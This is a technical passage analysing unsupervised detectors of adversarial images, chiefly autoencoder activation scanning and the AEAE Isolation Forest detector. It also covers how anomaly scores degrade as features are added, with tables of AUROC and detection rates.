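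For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 units. If the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, as expected for a clean image with independent units, the highest score is about 368. If 300 of the units have p-values below 0.1, the score is at least 300 × ln(10), or about 691. One clean image in ten would activate any one of those units as strongly, so only about 100 of the 1,000 units should have p-values that low by chance.

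Cintas and colleagues trained autoencoders on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The AUROC depended heavily on which layer they scanned:

| Layer | Fashion-MNIST, BIM | Fashion-MNIST, DeepFool | MNIST, BIM | MNIST, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.964 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Second convolution | 0.519 | 0.686 | 0.975 | 0.953 |
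| End of the encoder (latent code) | 0.473 | 0.479 | 0.374 | 0.423 |
| Fifth convolution | 0.413 | 0.474 | 0.228 | 0.193 |
| Output | 0.594 | 0.506 | 0.693 | 0.848 |

The first layer detected changes very well even though the BIM limit was 0.01, or less than 3 brightness levels. It is closest to the pixels, so it still contains the attack's fine texture, much of which later layers discard. Cintas and colleagues explain that the autoencoder maps the altered image onto the distribution it expects, as the autoencoder in the small example did when it gave (3, 0) a code of 1.5.

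Several of the later layers performed much worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.193 means that the adversarial image scored lower than the clean one in about four out of five pairs. The attack changed these activations, but it made the images look more normal to this method, which counts only unusually high activations. Only a supervised detector could learn to reverse the score.

The choice of layer therefore matters, and clean data alone doesn't show which layer is best. In these experiments, the first convolution and the pooling layer after it were consistently good, so either may be a sensible default.

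The strong results on greyscale images may not carry over to photographs. On CIFAR-10, Cintas and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.755 for FGSM with a limit of 0.10 (about 25 brightness levels) and 0.971 with a limit of 0.20. One likely reason is that MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images have plain black backgrounds, where even slight noise is unusual.

They also scanned the reconstruction errors of individual pixels instead of the activations. On MNIST under BIM, this gave an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.751 for the mean reconstruction error and 0.624 for a one-class SVM on the same errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the three methods scored 0.698, 0.641 and 0.478. Averaging can hide a strong signal in a few pixels. A detector given every pixel's error can also lose the signal, since the SVM did little better than chance across all the attacks.

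The autoencoder's training data also has to be reasonably clean. When 1% of the Fashion-MNIST training images were adversarial, the first layer's AUROC under BIM fell from 0.964 to 0.909, and with 9% it fell to 0.823.

### AEAE: two features and an Isolation Forest

Liu and colleagues' AutoEncoder-based Adversarial Examples (AEAE) detector combines reconstruction error and prediction distance in an Isolation Forest. The results below come from their 2022 preprint. *A lightweight unsupervised adversarial detector based on autoencoder and isolation forest* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a journal version with the same basic design.

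To build and use the detector, they follow these steps:

1. Train a shallow autoencoder on clean images, 50,000 from CIFAR-10 or 1,000 from ImageNet.
2. Calculate the mean squared reconstruction error and the prediction distance for each of 400 clean images.
3. Fit an Isolation Forest of 100 trees to these 400 pairs of numbers.
4. Calculate the same two numbers for each new image, and reject the image if the forest classifies the pair as an outlier.

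The autoencoder has three convolution layers, one pooling layer and one upsampling layer. Liu and colleagues report 40,451 parameters, which matches the layer sizes of the ImageNet version, but the layer sizes of the CIFAR-10 version give 11,011. Both are very small for an image model. The whole detector takes up 503 KB and processes a CIFAR-10 image in about 0.2 seconds, with the forest taking only 0.0003 seconds of that.

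If the convolutions preserve the image's width and height, the middle of the autoencoder has about 8,192 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, more than the image's 3,072 pixel values. The network probably still loses fine detail, because pooling keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring values in each channel. It would then work mainly as a smoothing filter, which is enough to remove some small attacks.

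For CIFAR-10, the prediction distance is the divergence KL(P‖Q) between the target model's probabilities for the image and for its copy. If the probabilities of two classes change from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88, 0.12), the distance is 0.002. If they change from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.10, 0.90), it is 0.75. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Liu and colleagues found this divergence uninformative and replaced it with a number that is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 otherwise.

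#### What the scatter plots show

Liu and colleagues plotted the reconstruction error of CIFAR-10 images against their prediction distance, once for PGD with a limit of 0.1 and once for CW. Under PGD, all the adversarial images had larger reconstruction errors than the clean ones, but similarly small prediction distances. Under CW, the reconstruction errors of the two groups overlapped, but most of the adversarial images had larger prediction distances than the clean ones.

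The sizes of the changes largely explain this. The autoencoder's average squared error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.00051 per pixel value. The PGD changes had an average L2 size of 3.804, or a mean squared change of about 0.0047 (3.804²/3072). The CW changes had an average L2 size of 0.157, or a mean squared change of only 0.000008. If the autoencoder removed the whole change, and the change was unrelated to the ordinary copying error, the error would become about ten times as large under PGD but would rise by less than 2% under CW. Ordinary differences between clean images could easily hide a 2% increase.

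These plots are good evidence for using both features, but weaker evidence for combining them with an Isolation Forest. Liu and colleagues point out that a suitable threshold on reconstruction error alone could detect all the PGD images. MagNet already flagged an input if any one of its separate tests did. Liu and colleagues do not compare the forest with a similar rule that sets a separate threshold on each of the two features.

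The forest may even be worse here, because its score stops rising once an input is beyond the clean range. A PGD image scores no higher than a point with the same prediction distance and the highest clean reconstruction error, and some clean images that are fairly unusual on both features could score higher. The detector may then have to reject those clean images to catch the PGD images, although a plain threshold would separate the two groups.

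#### Detection rates

Liu and colleagues report recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), and the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial. They tested FGSM, BIM and PGD with limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, DeepFool with one setting, and CW with four settings.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 recall | CIFAR-10 F1 | ImageNet recall | ImageNet F1 |
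|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 95% | 100% | 88% |
| BIM | 100% | 95% | 64–66% | 66–68% |
| PGD | 100% | 95% | 98–100% | 87–88% |
| DeepFool | 83% | 86% | 61% | 65% |
| CW | 79–85% | 84–87% | 60–84% | 58–73% |
| Reported average | 93.95% | 91.50% | 81.64% | 75.23% |

The averages depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Nine of the 14 settings allow changes of at least 25 brightness levels, about three times the common limit of 8. Average recall on the other five CIFAR-10 settings, which use DeepFool and CW, is 83%. The table also seems to count one attack twice. The changes to the BIM images with limits of 0.2 and 0.3 have the same average size on each data set, and the largest change is 0.2 in both cases.

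Liu and colleagues used only 100 clean images from CIFAR-10 and 50 from ImageNet, plus the adversarial images they made from them. With ten false alarms among 100 clean images, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The CW percentages on CIFAR-10 fit a test set of 96 adversarial images, of which the detector caught between 76 and 82. The four settings therefore differ by at most six images, which doesn't show that one is harder to detect than another.

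The ImageNet results are weaker than they may seem from the average F1 of 75.23%. If a test set has equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. AEAE had an F1 below 66.7% on five of the 14 ImageNet settings, including DeepFool and three of the four CW settings. The worst CW result has a recall of 60% and a precision of 56.6%. With equal numbers, this implies an FPR of 46%, so the detector was only slightly better than chance. Most of the other attacks' results imply an FPR close to the 28% calculated earlier for FGSM. It isn't clear why the CW results differ, since the FPR shouldn't depend on the attack.

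The prediction distance probably explains some of this weakness. It is always 0 or 1, so it can't distinguish a label that flips between two nearly equal classes from one that flips after a confident prediction. Suppose copying changes the label of a fifth of the clean photographs. Small attacks have ordinary reconstruction errors, so the detector can't distinguish those photographs from attacked ones whose labels also change. It must either flag many clean images or miss many attacks. Label changes on clean photographs may well be common, because many ImageNet classes are similar and the target model was only 71.34% accurate.

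Large photographs also seem to make the reconstruction error less useful. The average error on clean ImageNet images was 0.00128, and the mean squared change under BIM with a limit of 0.1 was about 0.0032, only 2.5 times as large. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, however, because BIM with a limit of 0.2 made changes almost as large as PGD with a limit of 0.1, but the detector caught 66% of the BIM images and 98% of the PGD ones.

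#### The comparison with other detectors

Liu and colleagues also compared AEAE with six other detectors on CIFAR-10. Three of these are supervised:

- KD+BU combines kernel density, a measure of how close an input's activations are to those of training images, with Bayesian uncertainty, which measures how much the prediction varies when parts of the target model are randomly switched off.
- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours.
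- NSS (natural scene statistics) looks for departures from the usual statistics of natural images.

The other three (NIC, feature squeezing and MagNet) train only on clean data, as AEAE does. Aldahdooh and colleagues sort the six into the same two groups.

The table below averages the results over nine attack settings. FGSM, BIM and PGD each appear with limits of 8 and 16 levels. The last column covers only DeepFool and two high-confidence versions of CW.

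| Detector | Trained on attacks | Average TPR | Average FPR | TPR on DeepFool and CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEAE | No | 94.6% | 10.0% | 83.7% |
| NIC | No | 81.5% | 10.1% | 77.2% |
| Feature squeezing | No | 26.0% | 5.1% | 50.6% |
| MagNet | No | 7.2% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| LID | Yes | 76.5% | 5.8% | 57.9% |
| NSS | Yes | 70.4% | 6.6% | 52.1% |
| KD+BU | Yes | 62.8% | 3.0% | 40.3% |

Two of these averages differ from those Liu and colleagues report. They give AEAE's average as 95.57% in their table and 95.70% in their text, but its nine results average 94.57%. LID's results average 76.45%, not the reported 69.34%. With the corrected averages, AEAE still ranks first, but LID moves ahead of NSS.

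The comparison with NIC is the fairest, because the two detectors have nearly the same FPR. AEAE's advantage comes mostly from FGSM, where it caught every image, while NIC caught 43.64% at 8 levels and 58.48% at 16. On BIM and PGD, NIC was as good or almost as good. On DeepFool, AEAE caught 85.56% and NIC caught 84.91%, a difference too small to matter in a test of this size.

The other detectors had much lower false positive rates, so their lower TPRs are hard to interpret. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for clean and adversarial images. If it catches 20% of attacks at MagNet's FPR of 0.77%, it would catch about 62% at an FPR of 10%. AEAE might still come first if all the detectors had the same FPR, but we can't tell from the published table. An FPR of 10% is also high for normal use, where most inputs are clean.

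The comparison also puts MagNet at a disadvantage by using its reconstruction test without its prediction test. AEAE's own scatter plots show that a prediction-based feature helps considerably in detecting CW attacks.

The detectors also protected different target models. The figures for the six competitors match those that Aldahdooh and colleagues measured on an eight-layer network with 89.11% accuracy. AEAE protected a DenseNet, a much deeper network with 94.84% accuracy. These attacks depend on the target model's gradients, so the adversarial images differed too. The same review also covers SFAD, a detector trained on clean data, but the comparison omits it. SFAD caught slightly more DeepFool images than AEAE (89.57%, at an FPR of 10.9%), although it averaged only about 53% over the nine settings.

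AEAE's perfect detection at 8 levels is its most surprising result. An FGSM change of that size has a mean squared value of about 0.001, twice the average clean reconstruction error, and BIM and PGD changes are usually smaller. The detector could catch all of them if clean errors vary little or if the prediction distance also helps. But the only PGD scatter plot is for a limit of 0.1, more than three times as large, so it doesn't show which feature allowed the detection at 8 levels. This test is worth repeating on more images.

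### Attackers who know about the autoencoder

Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker has full access to the target model but doesn't know about the detector, so their results don't show how AEAE would perform against an adaptive attacker.

Meng tested part of MagNet against a better-informed attacker. The standard CW attack could not handle several networks that make separate decisions, so Meng removed the detectors and attacked the reformer and the target model together. Accuracy fell to about zero when the attacker targeted the same autoencoder the defence used. Meng then trained eight different autoencoders and had the defence pick one at random for each test. Accuracy rose to about 81%, roughly as expected if the attacker guessed correctly one time in eight and mostly failed otherwise. This protection depends on the attacker preparing for only one of the eight. Aldahdooh and colleagues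 list MagNet among the detectors that later attacks circumvented.

To evade AEAE, an attacker would need a change that survives the copying but barely raises the reconstruction error. The dip in MagNet's results suggests that a medium-sized change might work. AEAE's main CIFAR-10 table has no attacks between DeepFool, whose changes have an average L2 size of 0.23, and BIM, whose changes average 3.18. The comparison table includes some attacks that probably fall in that range, but none of them takes the detector into account. An attacker with the autoencoder's weights could also compute how each pixel affects both features on CIFAR-10, then search directly for an image that the target model mislabels but whose features stay within the clean range.

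## Why do anomaly scores lose contrast as features are added?

AEAE gives its Isolation Forest only two numbers per image. Detectors that use raw pixels or hidden activations can have thousands of features, and their scores for clean and adversarial inputs often become harder to tell apart as the number of features, d, grows. The usual explanation is the "curse of dimensionality", but this term covers at least three different effects:

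- Distance concentration makes the distances between points nearly equal, relative to their size.
- Dilution affects detectors that use a few features at a time, because they rarely pick the informative ones.
- A spread-out shift changes many features slightly, so the ordinary variation of all those features can hide it.

Distance concentration is the best known of these, but it does less harm by itself than its reputation suggests.

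### Distance concentration

Suppose that clean inputs have d independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance of an input x from the mean is

‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²

Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For large d, the distance itself is approximately

‖x‖ ≈ √d + (‖x‖² − d) / (2√d)

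Its standard deviation is therefore about √(2d)/(2√d) = 0.71, whatever d is. The typical distance keeps growing while the spread stays the same:

| Features | Typical distance from the mean | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.70 | 23% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.71 | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.71 | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 0.71 | 0.7% |

Distances between pairs of points behave in the same way, with a typical value of √(2d) and a standard deviation of about 1. In a simulation with 100 random points in *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021), the variance of the pairwise distances stayed between 0.74 and 1.10 for all six values of d tested.

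The effect doesn't require normally distributed features. If the features are independent and have the same distribution, the distance from the mean has a standard deviation of about ½√(κ − 1) times that of a single feature, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. The multiplier is 0.71 for a normal distribution (κ = 3) and 0.45 for a uniform one (κ = 1.8). Changing the distance measure doesn't help much. *High-dimensional p-norms* (2013) describes the same effect for distances that replace the square with another exponent. Ting and Zhu (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, found that exponents below 1 delayed the effect up to about 1,000 features but didn't prevent it beyond that.

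*Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012) gives the best-known consequence, a theorem by Beyer and others. If the relative spread of distances goes to zero as the number of features d grows, so does (Dmax − Dmin)/Dmin, where Dmax and Dmin are the distances to the farthest and nearest points. Scores that compare distances also lose contrast. In Angiulli's simulations with uniform data, all LOF scores approached 1, the value for an ordinary point.

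However, a detector only needs to rank adversarial inputs above clean ones, which is all the AUROC measures. Dividing every score by 100 would make the scores look more alike without changing the AUROC. Detection depends on the gap between clean and adversarial inputs relative to the spread of the scores, and that spread doesn't shrink here in absolute terms.

Zimek and colleagues conclude that concentration "per se is not the main problem". In one of their examples, an outlier lies two standard deviations from the mean on every feature. With d features, its distance from the mean is 2√d, compared with about √d for a clean point. The gap is about 4.6 standard deviations of the clean distances with 10 features and 141 with 10,000, so the outlier becomes easier to detect as features are added.

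Concentration does make thresholds fragile. Suppose that a detector flags the most distant 5% of clean inputs, and that every feature later varies 1% more than it did in the training data. With 10 features, the false positive rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. With 10,000, it rises to about 41%, because a 1% increase in distance is now larger than the standard deviation. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) makes a similar point about normalizing flows, models that transform data into a standard normal distribution. It proves that

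Pr(|‖x‖² − d| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(8d)) for 0 < t < d

With d = 10,000 features, fewer than 8 points in a million can have a squared distance that differs from d by more than 10%. According to the paper, small errors in the model matter more as d grows.

### Angiulli's experiment with Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest's scores also concentrate, even though it doesn't calculate distances. Angiulli ran it with the usual 100 trees and subsamples of 256 on random data with independent features. On normally distributed data, the standard deviation of the scores was 10.3% of their mean with one feature, 7.8% with 10, 3.2% with 100, 2.3% with 1,000 and 1.8% with 10,000.

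The ranking of the points also got worse. Angiulli plotted the scores for uniform data against distance from the mean. The most distant points had the highest scores with 10 features, but with 10,000 the score was almost independent of distance. He suggests that this is because points in high dimensions lie near the surface of a sphere, so random cuts parallel to the axes probably need about the same number of steps to isolate any of them.

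He then measured accuracy on 1,000 standard normal points, labelling the 5% farthest from the centre as outliers. Isolation Forest's AUROC fell from 0.979 with 10 features to 0.578 with 10,000. Its precision fell from 0.414 with 100 features to 0.080 with 10,000. Random guessing would give a precision of 0.05.

Concentration can't be the whole explanation, because Angiulli's own score, CFOF, had an average AUROC of 0.996 on the 10,000-feature data. CFOF scores a point x by how many nearest neighbours each point must count before enough points include x. The outliers were only about 1.5% farther from the centre than the other points, but a method that compares points across all features at once could still detect them.

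An Isolation Forest uses much less of each point. With a depth limit of 8, a point passes at most 800 splits in 100 trees, so its score can depend on at most 800 of its 10,000 values. Even the exact sum of those 800 values' squares would have a correlation of only √0.08, or 0.28, with the full squared distance, which would give an AUROC of roughly 0.67. The forest's AUROC of 0.578 is lower, as one would expect from random cuts that use each value only coarsely.

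This test is severe in one respect, because the outliers are just the most distant members of the clean distribution. An adversarial input comes from a different process and may differ from clean inputs more than these outliers do. It may also differ on only a few features, which creates a different problem for the forest.

### Dilution

If only one of d features is informative, each random split in an isolation tree misses it with probability 1 − 1/d. A path of at most 8 splits therefore uses it with a probability of at most

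1 − (1 − 1/d)⁸

Isolation Forest chooses the feature for each split at random. If only one feature is informative, the chance that a path of eight splits uses it at least once is 57% with 10 features, 7.7% with 100 and 0.8% with 1,000. In a forest of 100 trees, that feature affects a given input's path in about 57, 8 or 1 trees, respectively.

A rough calculation shows what this does to accuracy. Suppose that a path that uses the informative feature is three splits shorter for an adversarial input than for a clean one, and that other paths are unaffected. With 256 points per tree, shortening the average path by m splits multiplies the score by 2^(m/10.2). The table compares the resulting rise in the score with the spread that Angiulli measured, assuming normally distributed scores with the same spread for both groups:

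| Features | Paths that use the informative one | Rise in score | Spread of clean scores | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 12% | 7.8% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 7.7% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 2.3% | 0.52 |

The three-split reduction is an assumption, but with a different figure the signal would still shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d, while the spread of the clean scores would shrink much more slowly. Growing more trees would average out some of the noise, but it would not raise the share of paths that use the informative feature, and ordinary variation in the other features would still affect the scores.

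Dilution is worse for inputs that are unusual only in a combination of features. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) identifies such anomalies as a weakness of the standard forest. If a path must split on two particular features to reveal the anomaly, the probability that it splits on both is at most 31% with 10 features, 0.5% with 100 and 0.006% with 1,000.

Adding features dilutes the informative ones only if the new features are less informative than the old ones. If a tenth of the features are informative, a path with 8 splits has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of using at least one of them, whether there are 10 features or 10,000.

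Another of Angiulli's experiments fits this explanation. He generated two equally large clusters, one much tighter than the other, and took the 5% of points farthest from their cluster's centre. He then moved these points another 20% away from the centre, which changed every feature. Isolation Forest's AUROC fell only from 0.760 with 10 features to 0.737 with 10,000, because all the added features carried some of the signal. Isolation Forest probably missed most of the outliers in the tight cluster in both cases, since its precision stayed just below one half.

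The effects vary more in benchmarks with added irrelevant features. *PIDForest* (2019) reports losses of 15% and 20% for Isolation Forest on two data sets, while *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) finds that Isolation Forest degrades less than competing methods.

A detector can avoid this kind of dilution by using all the features in every split. The Isolation Kernel of Ting and Zhu draws ψ points from the data and divides the space into Voronoi cells by assigning each input to the nearest point. It does this t times, with a new sample each time. The similarity of two inputs is the share of the t divisions in which they fall into the same cell. Ting and Zhu prove that two randomly drawn inputs share a cell in all t divisions with probability at most 1/ψᵗ, regardless of d.

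"Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Isolation Kernel" proves that the kernel can distinguish two inputs in high dimensions. This applies equally to two clean inputs, so it doesn't show that adversarial inputs get higher anomaly scores. The proof also covers only Voronoi cells, so it doesn't apply to the axis-parallel trees of a standard Isolation Forest.

### A small shift spread over many features

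A detector that uses every feature can still lose accuracy as features are added. Suppose again that clean inputs are standard normal, and that an attack adds a fixed shift δ with squared length ‖δ‖² = 40. If the shift is spread evenly across the features, it moves each one by 2 standard deviations when d = 10, but by only 0.063 when d = 10,000.

A one-class detector that knows only the clean distribution has no reason to prefer one direction over another here, because standard normal data looks the same from every side. Squared distance from the mean is therefore a natural anomaly score. For a clean input z, it has mean d and variance 2d, since it follows a chi-square distribution, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes. For an adversarial input it is

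‖z + δ‖² = ‖z‖² + 2 z·δ + ‖δ‖²

The last term raises the mean by 40. The middle term has mean 0 and variance 4 × 40 = 160, and it is uncorrelated with ‖z‖², so the total variance is 2d + 160. The difference between the scores of a random adversarial input and a random clean one then has mean 40 and variance 4d + 160. If the scores are approximately normal, the probability that this difference is positive is

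AUROC ≈ Φ(40 / √(4d + 160))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The signal is always 40, but every added feature contributes more noise.

Now suppose a detector is given the direction of the shift. It can score an input by its projection on that direction, z·δ/‖δ‖. This score has standard deviation 1 for both groups, and the shift raises its mean by √40, or about 6.3. The AUROC is Φ(√40/√2) = Φ(4.47), which is above 0.999 for any d because the other d − 1 directions add no noise to the score.

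The result also depends on what stays fixed as d grows. The last column of the table gives the AUROC for distance from the mean if the attack instead moves every feature by 0.2 standard deviations:

| Features | Distance score, ‖δ‖² = 40 | Known direction, ‖δ‖² = 40 | Distance score, 0.2 per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.998 | above 0.999 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.95 | above 0.999 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | above 0.999 | 0.73 |
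| 10,000 | 0.58 | above 0.999 | 0.98 |

(The 0.58 for a fixed total shift is close to the AUROC in Angiulli's experiment only by coincidence.)

If each feature shifts by 0.2, the squared length of the shift grows in proportion to the number of features, d, while the noise grows only as √d, so accuracy improves. An L∞ limit on an attack can resemble this case because it allows a larger total change in a larger image, whereas an L2 limit fixes the total change however many pixels the image has. But these limits apply to pixels, and a feature that the detector calculates from the image may carry a large share of the attack's effect or none.

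The known-direction result is an upper limit for a supervised detector, which must first learn the direction from data. Suppose it has n clean and n adversarial examples and uses the difference between their two averages as its direction. Sampling error adds a variance of 2/n to each feature of this difference, or 2d/n in total. The AUROC becomes approximately

Φ(40 / √(80 + 4d/n))

With 10,000 features, this gives 0.58 for one example of each kind, 0.73 for 10, 0.97 for 100 and above 0.999 for 1,000. With one example of each, the supervised detector does no better than distance from the mean. Its advantage comes entirely from having enough examples, and it needs more of them when there are more features.

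The calculation also assumes that every attack shifts every input in the same direction. Real attacks follow the gradient of the target model, which varies from input to input, and an unseen attack may use directions that the training attacks did not. A supervised detector would then have to learn many directions or a more general pattern, so its measured accuracy can fall well below this limit. The calculation further assumes that the features are independent and normal, that the detector knows their mean and variance exactly, and that the attack changes only the mean.

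### How much clean data a detector needs

A one-class detector has to estimate where clean inputs lie, which takes more data as the number of features, d, grows. Suppose it divides each feature into a "low" half and a "high" half, giving 2^d combinations. With 16 features there are 65,536 combinations, more than the 50,000 images on which Liu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 autoencoder. Most combinations would therefore contain one image or none, and an empty one would be weak evidence that clean inputs never fall there.

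Detectors based on nearest neighbours have a similar problem. If the clean data fills a d-dimensional region, halving the typical distance to the nearest clean neighbour takes about 2^d times as many points, which is about a thousand times as many with 10 features and a million with 20. In *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015) describe the loss of quality in density estimates as a common difficulty in outlier detection, including for LOF.

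Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, exploits the emptiness of high-dimensional space. If clean data spans 90% of the permitted range on each of d features, the box around it fills 0.9^d of the permitted volume, which is 35% with 10 features and 0.003% with 100. With many features, a random point in the permitted volume will therefore almost certainly fall outside the clean region, whatever its shape. Sipple uses such points in place of real anomalies, training an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the observed data from uniformly random points.

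This makes unusual points easy to obtain, but they aren't necessarily useful. Suppose that clean inputs have 1,000 standard normal features and the random points come from the range −4 to 4. Clean inputs are then about 31.6 from the mean and random points about 73, so a boundary anywhere between 35 and 70 separates them almost perfectly. An adversarial shift with a squared length of 40 would increase the distance only to about 32.2, still well inside the boundary. Sipple's method also needs a clean sample that represents every normal mode of operation. His benchmark data sets had between 4 and 36 features, so his results are weak evidence of how well it would work with thousands.

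Assuming a simple shape for the clean region reduces the amount of data needed, but that amount still grows with d. For 100 features, the Mahalanobis distance requires a covariance matrix with 5,050 separate entries. Suppose the clean data is normally distributed and the detector estimates this matrix from 400 images, the number that Liu and colleagues used to fit their Isolation Forest. The average squared distance is about 100 for the training images but 134 for new clean ones, because the estimated matrix partly fits random variation in the training sample. A threshold that flags 5% of the training images would flag nearly three quarters of new clean images. With two features, the problem would practically disappear, because the two averages would be 2.00 and 2.02.

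Setting the threshold on held-out clean images would correct the false positive rate, but errors in the estimated matrix would still make the distance a noisier measure of how unusual an input is.

### The number of features is not the intrinsic dimension

The calculations so far treat the features as independent, but activations in a neural network are usually correlated because many units respond to the same content in the image. Angiulli describes the intrinsic dimension of a data set as the smallest number of variables needed to represent it. He notes that results for d independent features also apply to correlated features if the intrinsic dimension replaces d. von Brünken and colleagues likewise attribute distance concentration to intrinsic dimension rather than directly to the number of features.

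If all d features are copies of a single standard normal value z, the intrinsic dimension is 1 and distances from the mean don't concentrate at all. Each distance is √d × |z|, which averages 0.80√d. According to a bound in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, this is the lowest average possible for standard normal features, whether or not they are independent. The standard deviation is 0.60√d, which grows at the same rate as the average, so the relative spread is 76% with 10 features and with 10,000.

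Real data falls between these extremes, and one can estimate its intrinsic dimension from the distances between points. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a plane it quadruples the number. von Brünken and colleagues define a local intrinsic dimension from this rate of growth:

ID(r) = r f(r) / F(r)

Here F(r) is the probability that a random point lies within distance r, and f(r) is its derivative. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours in increasing order, their estimate is

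ID ≈ −1 / ((1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k))

The formula gives 1.03 for 100 neighbours at distances 1, 2, …, 100, as along a line, and 2.07 for distances √1, √2, …, √100, which are typical of a plane. The estimate is generally stable with about 100 neighbours but becomes noisier with fewer neighbours or a higher intrinsic dimension.

Ting and Zhu report a median intrinsic dimension below 25 for every high-dimensional real data set they tested, including CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values per image, and one data set with 3.2 million features. If these estimates are roughly right, distance concentration in real images should be much weaker than you would expect from the number of pixels.

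Intrinsic dimension alone doesn't determine whether distances are useful, though. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have low intrinsic dimension, but in Ting and Zhu's tests, 93% of a query's five nearest neighbours shared its class on MNIST and only 25% did on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give about 10%. The figure was 100% on synthetic data with high intrinsic dimension, which had 10,000 independent features and two well-separated clusters.

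Correlations also determine how well a detector detects a spread-out shift. Suppose clean inputs have 1,000 features but vary mainly in 20 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of those and 0.1 in each of the other 980. An attack adds a shift with a squared length of 4, spread evenly over all 1,000 directions. Ordinary distance from the mean gives an AUROC of only about 0.67, because the variation in the 20 main directions hides most of the change. A detector that measures only the other 980 directions has an AUROC above 0.999, because the shift there is large compared with the clean variation.

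Reconstruction error works in a similar way if the autoencoder copies the 20 main directions and discards the rest. But if an attack of the same squared length moves the input only within those 20 directions, the other 980 don't change. The AUROC of a score based on those 980 then falls to 0.5, while distance within the 20 directions gives about 0.66. Reducing the number of features can therefore remove either noise or the attack's signal, depending on which directions the attack moves the input in.

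## When does an Isolation Forest cope with many features?

If the share of useful features matters more than the total number, adding useless features should reduce an Isolation Forest's accuracy, but the forest should not fail while many useful features remain. Emmott, Das and colleagues tested this on ordinary anomaly data in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*. The forest lost accuracy, but less than most of the other detectors.

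### A test with added irrelevant features

Emmott and colleagues started with 19 public data sets, each with at least 1,000 points and at most 200 numerical features. They treated some classes in each set as normal and others as anomalous, then drew smaller benchmarks from the sets, 25,685 in total. The benchmarks differ in how rare the anomalies are, how tightly they cluster and how closely they resemble normal points.

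To create an irrelevant feature, they picked one of the original features and gave every point a random value from that feature's column. The new feature has the same distribution as the original, but its values are unrelated to which points are anomalous. They added such features until the average distance between points had grown by a factor of 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Distances grow roughly with the square root of the number of features, so doubling the average distance takes about four times as many features in total. A data set with 20 features would therefore receive about 60 irrelevant ones.

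They ran eight algorithms on every benchmark. Four of them are Isolation Forest, the one-class SVM, SVDD and LOF. The other four work as follows:

- Robust kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every data point, with less weight on outliers, and flags points where the sum of the bumps is low.
- The Gaussian mixture ensemble describes the data as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters, averages over many such descriptions, and flags points that they make improbable.
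- Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) measures the angles between pairs of neighbours as seen from a point. These angles vary little if the point lies outside the data, because its neighbours are then all in similar directions.
- LODA projects the data onto many random directions, each involving about √d of the d features, and flags points that fall in sparse parts of the resulting histograms.

The meta-analysis averages logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which is 0 for random guessing. The last column of the table gives these averages converted back to AUROC.

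| Algorithm | Mean logit, no irrelevant features | Mean logit, many irrelevant features | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | 1.43 | 0.55 | 0.81 to 0.63 |
| ABOD | 1.37 | 0.44 | 0.80 to 0.61 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.79 to 0.61 |
| Isolation Forest | 1.31 | 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.69 |
| LOF | 1.18 | 0.62 | 0.76 to 0.65 |
| LODA | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.75 to 0.64 |
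| One-class SVM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 to 0.64 |
| SVDD | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.50 to 0.58 |

Isolation Forest ranked fourth without irrelevant features and first with many. The three methods ahead of it lost the most accuracy. LODA and LOF lost only slightly more than the forest (0.52 and 0.56, compared with 0.50), so the forest isn't uniquely robust. The one-class SVM and SVDD did not get worse, but their accuracy was already low, which Emmott and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of choosing good settings.

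The forest's advantage is larger at the top of the ranking. Average precision, which depends most on whether the highest-scored inputs are anomalies, fell from 3.2 to 2.7 times the level expected from random guessing for Isolation Forest, and from 3.2 to 2.0 times for kernel density estimation.

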